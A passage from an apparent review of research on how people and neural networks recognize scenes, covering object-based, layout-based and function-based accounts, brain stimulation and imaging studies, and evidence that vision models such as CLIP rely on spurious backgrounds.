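The third version also recorded which quarter of the picture each object was in. Accuracy fell slightly, to 89.6%. Position added little information, because 48% of the objects occurred in only one category and most of the others appeared in similar places regardless of the scene. Recording position also quadrupled the number of measurements without adding any training photographs, which probably explains the small drop. However, quarters of a flat picture are a crude measure of arrangement. Greene notes that a telephone on top of a table suggests a conference room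 rather than a dining room, but her classifier could not register that one object was on top of another.

A list of a scene's objects is thus nearly enough to identify the scene, but a viewer may not have such a list after a brief glance. Greene cites a strict test in which people could accurately report only one object from a scene shown for 250 milliseconds and then masked. She therefore calculated how well a single object would indicate the scene's category. The largest object in a photograph had an average specificity of 0.32 for its scene category, and the object nearest the centre had 0.33. The combined specificity of a category's five most frequent objects was 0.78.

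People's mistakes also fit poorly with the idea that they recognize scenes from a list of objects. Greene compared her classifiers with people who had judged briefly shown scenes in an earlier experiment. The object-list classifier was as sensitive as they were, but its confusions between individual categories were almost unrelated to theirs (r = 0.04). When she grouped the categories into natural, urban and indoor, its errors were negatively correlated with people's (r = −0.88), while the errors of the classifier that used statistics without object names were positively correlated with them (r = 0.79). These last two correlations are fragile because three groups provide very few data points.

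The 92% figure probably makes the object view look stronger than it is. The people who labelled the photographs could see each whole scene for as long as they liked, and could use the room to decide whether a small dark box was a nightstand. Some of the names, such as "ocean" and "skyscraper", nearly identify the category by themselves. The indoor photographs also came largely from property websites and showed idealized rooms. When Greene trained a classifier on statistics that leave out object names, using her main collection, and tested it on more ordinary snapshots from the same 16 categories, accuracy fell from 61% to 17%.

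### One object at a time

The human data for the comparison come from four experiments by Wiesmann and Võ with single cut-out objects. Each experiment had different participants, but all four started from the same 240 black-and-white photographs, 15 from each of 16 categories. Chance accuracy was again 6.25% for the category and 50% for indoor versus outdoor.

| Experiment | People | What they saw | Duration | Indoor or outdoor correct | Category correct |
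|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | Object at its original size and position | 1 second | 96.6% | 73.3% |
| 2 | 62 | The same | 50 ms | 86.9% | 52.6% |
| 3 | 46 | Object scaled to a standard size and centred | 50 ms | 93.5% | 62.1% |
| 4 | 43 | A typical example of the object from a web search | 50 ms | 93.3% | 55.2% |

In the first experiment, participants then rated how diagnostic each object was and how strongly it served as an anchor. An anchor is a large, usually stationary object that predicts which smaller things will be near it and where. A sink, for example, predicts soap beside the tap and a mirror above. Anchors help people search a room, so they might also help people recognize the room.

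Anchor objects seem to help people recognize scenes because most of them, such as stoves, are also diagnostic. Every object with an average anchor rating of at least 5 out of 6 led people to the right category at least 90% of the time, but so did many objects with low anchor ratings. Once Wiesmann and Võ's statistical model included diagnosticity ratings, adding anchor ratings did not significantly improve its predictions.

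The second experiment cut the viewing time to 50 milliseconds. For more than 85% of the objects, viewers' category accuracy was still above chance. But no mask followed the picture, so viewers may have had longer than 50 milliseconds to process the object.

Participants in this experiment also rated each object on ten properties. Wiesmann and Võ set aside the overall rating of diagnosticity and searched for the smallest set of the others that predicted people's accuracy well. They started with no properties and added one only if it improved the predictions enough to justify the added complexity. The top-ranked model used specificity, frequency, how often people use the object, how well it predicts other objects, and its size and position in the picture. A simpler model, with only specificity, frequency and the share of the picture the object covered, scored almost exactly as well. A further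 test found that leaving out the ratings of how often people use the object and how well it predicts other objects did not make the fit significantly worse, so Wiesmann and Võ concluded that specificity and frequency matter most.

An object's size on the screen probably mattered because viewers can identify a large object more easily in a glimpse. Its real-life size and how easily someone could move it made little difference.

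Objects rated as conveying more about a scene's size or layout were not much better at revealing its category. This gives little support to the idea that the cut-outs worked by hinting at the shape of the room, even though each object kept its original size and position. Wiesmann and Võ don't count the result as evidence against the layout view, because layout normally emerges from several objects together.

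The third experiment removed the differences in size and position. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points for indoor scenes but only 4.8 for outdoor ones, so objects that were hard to see had caused much of the earlier difficulty with indoor scenes. Specificity and frequency remained the most important properties. How often people use an object now mattered too, apparently because viewers could make out small household things they had missed before.

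A chair cut from a restaurant photograph may look like a restaurant chair, which gives the viewer more information than the word "chair" would. In their fourth experiment, Wiesmann and Võ therefore replaced the cut-outs with 129 typical images of the same kinds of object. Accuracy was about seven points lower than in the third experiment but still far above chance, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from knowing what the object is, and a smaller part from how the particular example looks. The control was incomplete because Wiesmann and Võ looked for a separate typical image for each scene category, so the restaurant chair and the classroom chair could still differ in style.

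### Beliefs about objects and counts of objects

Wiesmann and Võ found that participants' own ratings of frequency and specificity predicted people's answers better than values calculated from any of three sets of labelled photographs. The sets were ADE20K, a database with more than 22,000 labelled scene images; the 8,035 of those images that belonged to the study's 16 categories; and 400 photographs that Wiesmann and Võ labelled themselves.

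Wiesmann and Võ compared the models on a score that falls as predictions become more accurate and rises with complexity, so lower is better. For the second experiment, the average ratings scored 13,378, compared with 13,454 for the best of the three sets of counts and 13,483 for the full database. The ratings also scored better than the best counts (11,592 against 11,790) at predicting the answers of the first experiment's participants, who had not supplied the ratings.

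People's ratings may have predicted behaviour better than the database counts because the database gives all chairs the same label, whereas people can tell an office chair from a kitchen chair. But the ratings kept their advantage in the fourth experiment, so if its typical images removed most of these differences, labelling cannot be the whole explanation. Another possible reason is that the participants were mostly German students, while ADE20K contains many American interiors. People also tend to overestimate how often objects occur, but if they choose a scene category based on these beliefs, the beliefs will predict their choices better than the true frequencies.

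The ratings may partly measure how easy each picture was to categorize. Participants rated the same pictures that they had just categorized, and the rating questions named the correct category. Finding a picture unmistakably kitchen-like may lead someone to agree that the object "only occurs" in kitchens. Using one group's ratings to predict another group's results does not solve this, since a picture that is easy for one group is probably easy for the other. Counts from a database cannot be biased in this way, so the comparison may exaggerate the advantage of beliefs.

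### From a single object to a furnished room

These experiments show that one object can be enough to recognize a scene when conditions favour it. Wiesmann and Võ chose objects that independent observers recognized easily and judged typical of their kind. They left out many small or half-hidden things and objects seen from odd angles. They also selected the object for the viewer, whereas someone glancing into a real kitchen has to find the stove among some 30 other objects. Greene's figures suggest that choosing the largest or most central one would often mislead. Even with the chosen objects and a full second to look, people named the wrong category more than a quarter of the time.

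Wiesmann and Võ accept that objects don't always identify a scene, and say that recognizing objects is one plausible way among several to recognize it. For example, a shower installed in a kitchen would suggest the wrong room, and a desert contains hardly any objects.

Wiesmann and Võ review studies of whole scenes in which people categorized the scenes less accurately when experimenters removed objects or added incongruent ones. So objects matter even when the rest of the scene is visible. But removing a large object also changes the picture's texture and layout, and a drop in accuracy does not show whether viewers relied on one object or many.

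Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, tested whether viewers identify the objects first and work out the scene from them. They showed line drawings for 150 milliseconds, some of which contained something out of place. Viewers could tell that a fire hydrant doesn't belong in a kitchen from a list of the objects alone, but to tell that a hydrant on top of a mailbox in a street is wrong, they would also need to know how the two objects relate. If viewers identified the objects first, they should have noticed the hydrant in the kitchen sooner, but they did not. A hydrant in the wrong kind of scene was also no harder to detect than one in the wrong position.

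In the same experiments, an out-of-place object did not make the other objects harder to detect. This counts against the strict single-object view. If any diagnostic object could activate a frame, a hydrant in a kitchen should sometimes have activated the "street" frame and interfered with perception of the kitchen.

Henderson is cautious about the results of Biederman and colleagues, who told participants the target's name before each drawing appeared. Participants could have looked for a few of the target's features without identifying it in the ordinary way, or made educated guesses about what belonged in the scene. Henderson also argues that objects can prime related objects directly, without any knowledge of the scene, which would produce some of the same effects.

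Brain recordings suggest that the rest of a scene's contents affect how quickly people process it. Ruth, Rosenberg and Greene (2026), in *Object-Based Information Predicts Delayed Neural Decoding of Scenes*, used algorithms to label the objects in 67,000 scenes, then recorded electrical activity from the scalps of people viewing the 20 scenes with the most varied contents and the 20 with the least. A classifier's accuracy at identifying the picture being viewed peaked at 112 milliseconds for the least varied scenes and 284 milliseconds for the most varied. If viewers needed only one diagnostic object, variety in the other contents would not obviously cause such a delay. But the signals distinguished individual pictures rather than scene categories, and participants were watching for a colour change in the border. Visual clutter may explain the delay just as well as object variety does.

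A pair of objects is the simplest case in which viewers have to combine evidence. In *Do Simultaneously Viewed Objects Influence Scene Recognition Individually or as Groups?*, Gagne and MacEvoy (2014) showed 20 people a pair of objects for 80 milliseconds, then a mask, then a scene for 80 milliseconds and another mask. The participants typed what the scene was. For example, they might see two beach objects, or a beach ball and a shopping cart, before a picture of a gym. In a second experiment, 18 people chose the scene from four categories instead of typing it.

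Both kinds of wrong pair reduced accuracy equally, but people were less likely to mistake the scene for one that the objects came from when the two objects belonged to different scenes. If viewers relied only on the single most diagnostic object, a beach ball should have misled them as often when it appeared with a shopping cart as when it appeared with another beach object. Gagne and MacEvoy conclude that people also use knowledge of which objects occur together. Simply pooling the evidence from each object might produce the same result, since two beach objects are evidence for the same scene, while a beach ball and a shopping cart are evidence for different ones.

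In *Can a bathtub be in the bedroom scene?*, Setasartit, Chareunsouk and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of combining evidence from objects. Suppose each object's evidence for "kitchen" equals its specificity in the 300-room example, which is 1.00 for a stove and 0.27 for a chair. A viewer who relied on the most diagnostic object would score the pair 1.00, one who added the evidence would score it 1.27, and one who averaged it would score it 0.64. With averaging, a chair beside the stove therefore weakens the evidence for a kitchen.

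In 4,860 trials, nine participants viewed one or two objects and judged whether the objects matched the name of a room. Averaging the evidence from the objects fitted their answers best (r = 0.85, against roughly 0.70 to 0.80 for the alternatives). The fit rose to 0.93 when Setasartit and colleagues estimated the strength of each object's evidence from the answers themselves. Judgments about some rooms still depended heavily on one object, such as the bed for bedrooms. With so few participants, only nine objects and three kinds of room, the experiment cannot show how people combine the dozens of objects in an ordinary kitchen, where they can also see the walls and the shape of the space.

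## The view that people use both, or read what a place is for

In an ordinary photograph of a kitchen, the stove and the shape of the room both suggest a kitchen, so a viewer does not need to choose between them. Some researchers think people use whichever cue is more informative or easier to see at the time. Others think objects and layout matter mainly because they reveal what people can do in a place, such as cook a meal.

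### An object against a texture

Wiesmann and Võ set the two cues against each other to find out which has more influence. They presented the work at a conference in 2023 as *Interplay of Object and Global Scene Information During Scene Categorization* and published the full study as *Flexible Usage of Object and Global Scene Information During Human Scene Categorization* (2026).

They first measured how useful each cue was when the two did not conflict. People chose among 16 scene categories after seeing either a single object or a texture made from a whole scene. On average, the objects helped more. Even a fully detailed object on top of a scene texture did not fully explain how well people categorize scenes at a glance. People must therefore use something the combination lacks, perhaps the other objects or the exact arrangement of surfaces.

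Wiesmann and Võ then put an object from one category on a texture from another and asked people to choose between the two categories. For example, people might see a stove on a forest texture and choose between "kitchen" and "forest". People chose the object's category slightly more often. This preference shrank when Wiesmann and Võ left more time before the mask.

The texture had the least influence when processing time was shortest. This counts against the view that viewers always start with the whole scene and turn to its objects later, which predicts that the texture would have the most influence then. Wiesmann and Võ conclude that people relied more on global information as they got more time. But the preference would also shrink if people with more time noticed that the picture made no sense and guessed more often.

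The small preference for objects may also have arisen because the object was intact while the texture kept only part of the scene's layout.

### Looking for a fixed order

Recordings of brain activity also suggest that viewers do not need to process the whole scene first. In *More is not always better*, Rothenberg, Kallmayer and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 21 people viewing objects, whole scenes and textures from four categories: bedrooms, kitchens, cities and train stations. They then used a classifier to predict the category from the signals at each moment. Its accuracy peaked about 150 milliseconds after an object appeared, 250 milliseconds after a scene and 350 milliseconds after a texture.

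Rothenberg and colleagues suggest that scenes took longer because the informative object may not be where the viewer is looking. The experiment presented the object by itself, so the order of the peaks does not show that people viewing a whole kitchen identify the stove 100 milliseconds before they recognize the room. Textures are also hard to recognize, which could delay their peak for reasons unrelated to layout. The data are preliminary, and with only four categories, the classifier may have picked up the visual similarity between beds or between stoves.

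Another approach is to ask people what they saw. In *What do we perceive in a glance of a real-world scene?*, Fei-Fei, Iyer and colleagues (2007) showed 22 students 90 greyscale photographs of everyday places without telling them what to expect. Each photograph appeared for 27 to 500 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and the students then typed a description. Five other people compared all 1,980 descriptions with the photographs, using a list of 105 attributes that ranged from the general, such as "inanimate object", to the specific, such as a particular building.

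At the shortest exposures, people mostly reported sensory features such as shading and shape. Once they began to recognize things, there was little sign that they recognized either the scene or its objects first. They also tended to perceive scenes as outdoor ones. These results are hard to reconcile with a strict order of recognition, at least for what people can report.

However, people may have inferred the scene from an object, or the object from the scene, before they started typing. The instructions also included two sample descriptions, which began "City scene" and "Possibly outdoor" and went on to mention things in the picture. These examples could have encouraged people to report scenes and objects together, and to guess "outdoor" when unsure.

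Rutkowska (2025), in *Scene–object interactions in naturalistic vision*, directly compared how quickly people judge objects and settings. Each photograph showed an animal or a piece of furniture in a natural or man-made setting and appeared for 67 milliseconds. In one experiment, 31 people judged whether the object was natural or man-made and, in separate blocks, whether the setting was. They answered faster for objects (455 milliseconds against 473) but more accurately for settings (92.1% against 90.4%). Neither judgment had an advantage on a score that combined speed and accuracy.

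On that combined score, people found both the object and the setting harder to judge when the two didn't match. The mismatch delayed the fastest third of answers by an average of 2 milliseconds and the slowest third by 18. Rutkowska takes this as a sign that the mismatch affects people's decisions more than their initial perception.

This evidence counts against the idea that people always process scenes much faster than objects, or the reverse, but it cannot show that they process both at exactly the same speed. The objects were also fairly large, covering about 13% of the picture on average, and telling natural from man-made is much easier than telling a kitchen from a bathroom.

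### What people can do in a place

An army field kitchen may have neither the stove nor the enclosed shape of a home kitchen, but people cook in both. According to the functional account, a place's function determines its category, where "function" means the actions people could carry out there.

Greene and colleagues (2016) tested this account on 311 scene categories in *Visual scenes are categorized by function*. In about 5 million trials, people judged whether two photographs belonged to the same category. The researchers used these answers to calculate a distance between every pair of categories. In another 1.4 million trials, people matched the scenes with actions from the American Time Use Survey, which records how Americans spend their days. Two places were functionally close if people could do much the same things in them.

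The functional distances correlated with people's category judgments at 0.50, or 66% of the highest correlation possible with these data. Features from a CNN reached 0.39, lists of objects 0.33 and the similarity of the category names 0.27. Functions accounted for 85.5% of the variation that all the models together explained, and nearly half of the explained variation was captured only by functions.

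The results challenge the idea that a list of objects or a set of visual features fully explains how people group places, but they do not explain how a viewer gets from an image to a category. A viewer cannot see cooking in a picture of an empty kitchen. As *Category systems for real-world scenes* points out, actions require objects to act on or spaces to act in, so the viewer has to extract those from the image first. The functional model also faces the same objection as Greene and Oliva's property rankings, since people may have recognized each place before they chose its actions.

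The comparison may also have been unfavourable to layout. *Category systems for real-world scenes* notes that Oliva and Torralba designed the spatial envelope to distinguish eight basic-level categories, while the 311 categories in the functional study were more specific. Layout could be enough to recognize a street but not to tell one kind of street from another.

### Separating functions, objects and image features

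Places that people use in the same way usually contain similar objects and look alike, so it is hard to tell which similarity matters. Brain studies have the same problem. *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models* compared three explanations for activity in brain areas that respond strongly to scenes: the energy in an image's spatial frequencies, the distance to its main objects, and the categories of the scene and its contents. The three explanations mostly predicted the same variation in activity, so any of them could be right.

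In *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity*, Groen, Greene and colleagues (2018) reduced this overlap before collecting any data. They drew random sets of 30 categories from the 2016 study, with equal numbers of indoor, urban and natural scenes. For each of the 435 pairs in a set, they calculated three distances, one from the actions people could perform, one from the objects people had labelled, and one from a late layer of AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

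They then measured how strongly the three lists of distances correlated with one another in 10,000 sets, and kept drawing new sets until they found one with lower correlations than any of those. The correlations in this final set were between 0.23 and 0.26, so two places with similar functions could have very different objects or visual features.

Twenty people arranged photographs from these categories on a screen, placing similar ones close together. The instructions asked "how similar the scenes are, whatever that means to you", so as not to favour any of the explanations. Groen and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in these arrangements only one model could explain. For functions, this unique part is

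$$U_{\text{functions}} = R^2_{\text{all three}} - R^2_{\text{objects + network}},$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variation that a set of models explains. All three models together explained 50.3%. The unique part for functions was 37.6% of that, or about 18.9 percentage points, so objects and network features without functions would have explained about 31.4%.

The same participants had viewed each scene for half a second in a brain scanner. The table shows the results for their arrangements and for two scene-selective areas, the parahippocampal place area (PPA) and the occipital place area (OPA). The last three columns give each model's unique contribution as a percentage of what all three explained.

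| Model | Correlation with arrangements | Unique part: arrangements | Unique part: PPA | Unique part: OPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 0.29 | 37.6% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Network features | 0.26 | 29.0% | 71.1% | 68.9% |
| Objects | 0.16 | 1.4% | 5.3% | 2.3% |

Functions explained people's arrangements best, but their correlation was only slightly higher than that of network features, and the difference was not statistically significant. Network features explained responses in the scene-selective areas much better than functions did.

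People may have used objects even though the figures for them are small. Those figures include only what neither of the other models can explain. AlexNet had learned to name objects, so its features probably contain information about them. A stove also indicates that people can cook in the room, so its contribution could easily be counted under "cooking".

Participants in the scanner had been judging the arms of a small cross at the centre of the screen, so they might have paid too little attention to the scenes to register their functions. Groen and colleagues therefore asked eight people, four of them new, to name each scene silently. Naming the scenes strengthened the two areas' match with the network but did not clearly strengthen their match with functions.

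Functions did match activity in two regions outside the scene-selective areas, possibly because some of the photographs showed people in action. But activity in those two regions did not correlate with how people arranged the scenes. Groen and colleagues suggest that functions may matter mainly when people compare several scenes side by side, as they did when arranging the photographs but not in the scanner.

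If so, a place's function may matter more for organizing known places than for recognizing a kitchen from a glimpse. The experiment also shows that a network can match scene-selective cortex well without capturing everything people use to judge scenes.

### Separate routes in the brain

Scene-selective regions are parts of the brain that respond more to pictures of places than to faces or isolated objects. Besides the PPA and OPA, they include the retrosplenial cortex, which helps relate the current view to the wider surroundings. The main object-selective region, the lateral occipital complex (LOC), responds more to intact objects than to scrambled ones.

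A brain region can respond to an image without being needed to recognize it, so stronger evidence comes from transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which brief magnetic pulses disrupt activity near the surface of the brain. Rutkowska reviews a 2013 experiment by Dilks and colleagues in which pulses over the OPA impaired the recognition of scenes but not objects, while pulses over the LOC impaired the recognition of objects but not scenes. Wischnewski and Peelen replicated the result in 2021. The result is difficult to explain if people recognize every scene by first identifying its objects, because disrupting the LOC should then have impaired scene recognition too.

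However, scene-selective regions also respond to objects, so the division between objects and layout is not strict. *Object and Scene contributions to neural representations in natural images* found that object-based and layout-based descriptions matched activity in the PPA and OPA about equally well.

Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, looked for routes through the cortex without deciding in advance what information each should carry. They used brain scans of eight people who had viewed thousands of photographs. They measured how differently each of 180 areas per hemisphere responded to the two photographs in each pair, then linked areas that distinguished the photographs in similar ways.

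Two routes led from the early visual cortex. One ran along the lower, inner side of the brain to an area that includes the PPA. Activity there varied gradually from wide views to pictures dominated by objects, which fits a role in processing layout and surroundings. The other ran along the outer side, where the main distinction was whether a picture contained people or animals. When Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla removed the strongest shared distinction from each area's data, agreement between participants fell by 30.4% at the end of the outer route but only 3.7% at the end of the inner one.

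The outer route is therefore not a general route for objects such as stoves. It became weaker when Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla used only pictures without people or animals. They found both routes again in a second collection of varied scenes, but not in a collection of pictures centred on single objects. They inferred the direction of each route from which layers of vision networks best matched each area, so the analysis does not show that signals travel that way.

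### When the routes interact

Rutkowska used magnetic stimulation to test whether the LOC also helps people recognize scenes that are hard to make out. Participants saw a photograph for 50 milliseconds and judged whether it showed an indoor or outdoor place. Some photographs showed a degraded scene with one intact object, and others showed a slightly degraded scene without the object. Participants received two pulses, the first 60, 160 or 260 milliseconds after the photograph appeared.

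Among the 24 people who received pulses over the LOC, accuracy was 88.3% for scenes with an object and 90.9% for scenes without one. Among the 25 who received them over the OPA, the figures were 91.0% and 90.1%, which did not differ significantly. The contrast between the groups was significant, which suggests that the LOC contributes to scene recognition when an object helps clarify the scene. The earlier separation between the regions therefore seems to hold for clear, isolated images but not for all scenes.

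The same kinds of objects, such as chairs and dogs, appeared both indoors and outdoors, so the objects did not identify the type of place by themselves. Rutkowska suggests that an object's size, position and angle helped people work out the layout. If she is right, the object and layout views overlap, since a chair can help someone recognize a room by showing where the floor is and how far away the wall must be.

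In a further experiment with 51 people, accuracy was 75.2% for an object in a degraded scene, 64.3% when the background kept the scene's colours and spatial frequencies but lost its layout, and 61.9% for the same object on plain grey. An object therefore seems to help more when viewers can relate it to a layout. But the experiment did not include the degraded scenes without their objects, so some of the advantage may have come from the background alone.

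The timing of the interaction remains unclear. Earlier work found that the OPA helps people identify ambiguous objects between 160 and 200 milliseconds after a picture appears. Rutkowska hoped to find a similar window for the LOC's effect on scenes. Pulses over the LOC reduced accuracy most in the latest window, but the timing did not differ reliably between scenes with and without objects.

The effect of LOC stimulation was also small, and Rutkowska assigned people to the two groups by which region's stimulation had affected them more in an earlier session, rather than at random. Pulses over the OPA had no detectable effect on accuracy, even for scenes without objects, although earlier studies had found one. The pulses may have missed the OPA, because she located both regions in the left hemisphere using coordinates mirrored from the right.

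### Why people have no single strategy

Singer and colleagues compared different scene categorization tasks and found that people's response times in each were related to largely distinct sets of brain signals. A network could therefore resemble people in how it separates natural from man-made places, but not in how it tells kitchens from bathrooms.

People may also differ on the same task. In the experiment by Groen and colleagues, functions best matched the arrangements made by 12 participants, network features those made by seven, and objects those made by one. Some of these differences may be noise, because the individual correlations were low. Still, an average over the 20 people could describe a mixture of strategies that few of them used.

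A fair comparison between a model and people therefore has to use the same images, categories and question, and state how long people could look. It should compare the model with individuals as well as with their average. If a network relied on the stove and most people relied on the shape of the room, the network might still be using the same cue as some people.

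## The view that vision models lean on spurious backgrounds

A network might label an object "toaster" because of the kitchen counter around it. Many computer-vision researchers think networks often do this, and that it makes them unreliable when an object appears in an unusual place. Most of the evidence comes from object recognition, where the surroundings are context rather than part of what the network is asked to label. The best-known experiments date from 2016 to 2020 and used networks that newer designs have replaced.

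### Removing objects and swapping backgrounds

In *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) measured how much a network can learn from backgrounds alone. They used ImageNet photographs in which annotators had drawn boxes around the objects. They made background images by blackening everything inside the boxes, and object images by cropping to the boxes. They trained a separate copy of AlexNet on each kind. To compare the networks with people, they merged ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 127 and tested volunteers who knew the merged classes.

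| What the image showed | Network trained on such images | People |
|---|---|---|
| Object only | 75.32% | 81.25% |
| Background only | 41.65% | 18.36% |

People did somewhat better than the network with objects and much worse with backgrounds. The comparison favoured the network, which had been trained on 289,031 images with the objects blacked out. The black boxes covering the objects also revealed their size and proportions.

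The result shows only that backgrounds contain useful information. An AlexNet trained on whole photographs named the missing object in 3.83% of the background images, compared with 14.41% for one trained on backgrounds (both out of 1,000 classes). Ordinary training had not taught the model to identify many objects from the background alone, although the unfamiliar black boxes may also have lowered its accuracy.

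In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested whether networks can recognize familiar animals in new places. Their photographs came from camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by motion or heat, so pictures from the same camera have nearly the same background. They trained a network on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19.06% of new pictures from those locations and 41.04% of pictures from nine other locations in the region.

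Each location had its own mix of species, so a network that recognized a particular rock or bush could make a good guess at the animal. But the background cannot fully explain the higher error rate in new places. The rate still more than doubled there, from 8.14% to 19.56%, when Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animals. The crops kept a little background, and the cameras also differed in viewing angle and lighting. *WildIng* (2026) uses these photographs and others from the Serengeti to test how well models perform when the region changes.

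Artificial images avoid the differences between cameras. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by combining photographs of birds with backgrounds from Places. Most waterbirds appeared on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. They trained ResNet-50, a CNN, to tell the two kinds of bird apart. Its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background, was only 60.0%.

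Pasting an object onto a new background can itself make the object harder to recognize. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, controlled for this with a dataset called ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle. They cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another picture of the same class, or onto one from a random class. The cut edges are equally visible in both versions, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of the background's class:

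$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{same class}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random class}}$$

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones, a gap of 6.0 points. Across five ImageNet-trained networks, the gap ranged from 6 to 14 points. The same-class control was important because cutting and pasting lowered the ResNet-50's score by about 14 points, from 96.2% on the original photographs, even when the background's class stayed the same.

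Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made a network predict the background's class. This figure describes the worst case, and such backgrounds may be rare in practice.

More accurate networks were better at using backgrounds, but misleading backgrounds also hurt them less. That trend has continued. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) report that a large version of CLIP, a newer model, scores 91.9% on the random backgrounds. None of the networks that Xiao and colleagues listed scored above 78.0%.

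### Why training produces this reliance

Standard training adjusts a network to reduce its average loss, a penalty that grows as the network assigns less probability to the right label. Using a background that predicts the label lowers the loss, even if the background has nothing to do with the object.

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, 95% of each kind appear on their usual background, and the network can judge a bird's shape correctly 90% of the time, regardless of the background. Compared with using shape alone, combining shape and background in the statistically best way raises the network's accuracy from 90% to 95% and lowers its average loss from 0.33 to 0.12.

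Now consider a waterbird on land whose shape the network has judged correctly. The shape favours "waterbird" by 9 to 1, but the background favours "landbird" by 19 to 1:

$$\frac{P(\text{waterbird})}{P(\text{landbird})} = \frac{9}{1} \times \frac{1}{19} = \frac{9}{19}$$

The network gives "waterbird" a probability of 9/28, or 0.32, and predicts "landbird". It gets every bird on an unusual background wrong, although shape alone would have identified 90% of them correctly. This is still the best rule available as long as new pictures follow the same pattern, but it becomes a shortcut when they do not.

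Real networks can also memorize the exceptions. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but what it learned from those 56 did not generalize well to new pictures. When they stopped training early to leave less opportunity for memorization, worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7% while average accuracy stayed at 93.8%. When they kept the early stopping but minimized the loss of whichever group had the highest loss, instead of the average loss, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.0%. This is good evidence that minimizing average loss causes much of the problem, at least in a dataset with such a strong correlation.

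If the training data are responsible, different models trained on similar data should rely on backgrounds for the same classes. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared the accuracy of 89 models on pictures with and without the spurious cues typical of each class. Across classes, the accuracy gaps correlated at 0.69, on average, between pairs of models. A single figure for "background reliance" therefore doesn't show the large differences between classes.

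### CLIP and the CounterAnimal dataset

CLIP is a vision-language model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images, far more than ImageNet contains, so there was reason to hope that it had seen objects in enough different places to ignore the background. Early results were mixed. According to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP recognized 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water.

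CLIP could also depend heavily on the background for particular classes. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), adding visual noise to a background region cut CLIP's accuracy on loggerhead turtles by 53.8 points and ResNet-50's by 73.8. The turtles are one of several examples selected to illustrate known spurious cues, so these drops show how severe the problem can be but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

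Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argued that the usual tests made CLIP look too good, because researchers had designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet networks. The paper's dataset, CounterAnimal, is designed around CLIP's own weaknesses and has 45 kinds of animal. To build it, the team collected wildlife photographs, labelled the background of each by hand, and measured one CLIP model's accuracy on each animal against each background. If accuracy on an animal varied by more than 5% between backgrounds, they put the photographs with the easiest background in an "easy" group and those with the hardest in a "hard" group. The model recognized 97.62% of polar bears on snow, for example, but 70.91% on grass.

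That model's overall accuracy fell from 67.13% on the easy group to 36.95% on the hard group. The size of this drop means little by itself, because Wang and colleagues used the same model to choose the groups. But every other CLIP model they tested also did worse on the hard group, by 9 to 24 points. Larger models and models trained on better-filtered data tended to have smaller drops, but more training data did not reliably reduce the drop.

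Wang and colleagues inferred from these drops that CLIP relies on backgrounds, but the photographs also differ in other ways. A vulture against the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched and may be partly hidden. CLIP recognized 87.76% of the vultures against the sky and 41.84% of those in trees, and a network that ignored backgrounds might show a similar difference.

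Networks trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy than CLIP on the same photographs, which would be surprising if the hard photographs were simply harder to make out. This supports the view that CLIP relies on spurious backgrounds. But choosing backgrounds by CLIP's accuracy would also select for anything else that lowers CLIP's accuracy in particular, such as unusual poses.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested this by replacing the background with plain grey and enlarging the animal to fill the picture. For one CLIP model, the gap between the easy and hard groups shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half of it had some other cause. The background may not explain all of the remaining 6.5 points either, since enlarging the animals could have helped more in the hard group.

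### Masking groups of patches

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, went further and asked which part of the picture had led CLIP to each wrong answer. Their method produces an attribution map for one image and one label:

1. CLIP's image encoder divides the picture into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A separate summary vector collects information from all the patches, and CLIP compares it with the text of the label. The result is a similarity score, *s*.
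2. A clustering program sorts the patches into seven groups with similar numbers. One group might cover a bird and another the water around it.
3. The method blocks the summary vector from drawing on one group of patches at a time and computes the score again. For group *k*, the new score is $s_k$.
4. The drop in the score measures how much the group contributed. Dividing each drop by the total gives the group's weight in the map:

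$$\Delta s_k = s - s_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{\Delta s_k}{\sum_j \Delta s_j}$$

Suppose the score for "water snake" is 0.30. Blocking the water lowers it to 0.24, blocking the animal lowers it to 0.28, and blocking anything else has no effect. The water then gets a weight of 0.06/0.08 = 0.75 and the animal gets 0.25.

To classify CLIP's errors, Agarwal and colleagues made a map for each wrong label it chose. They used another program, GroundedSAM, to outline the objects in the picture, and called the error background-driven if the map overlapped more with the background than with the objects. For the other errors, they asked GPT-4o whether the right and wrong classes look alike, as chimpanzees and siamangs do.

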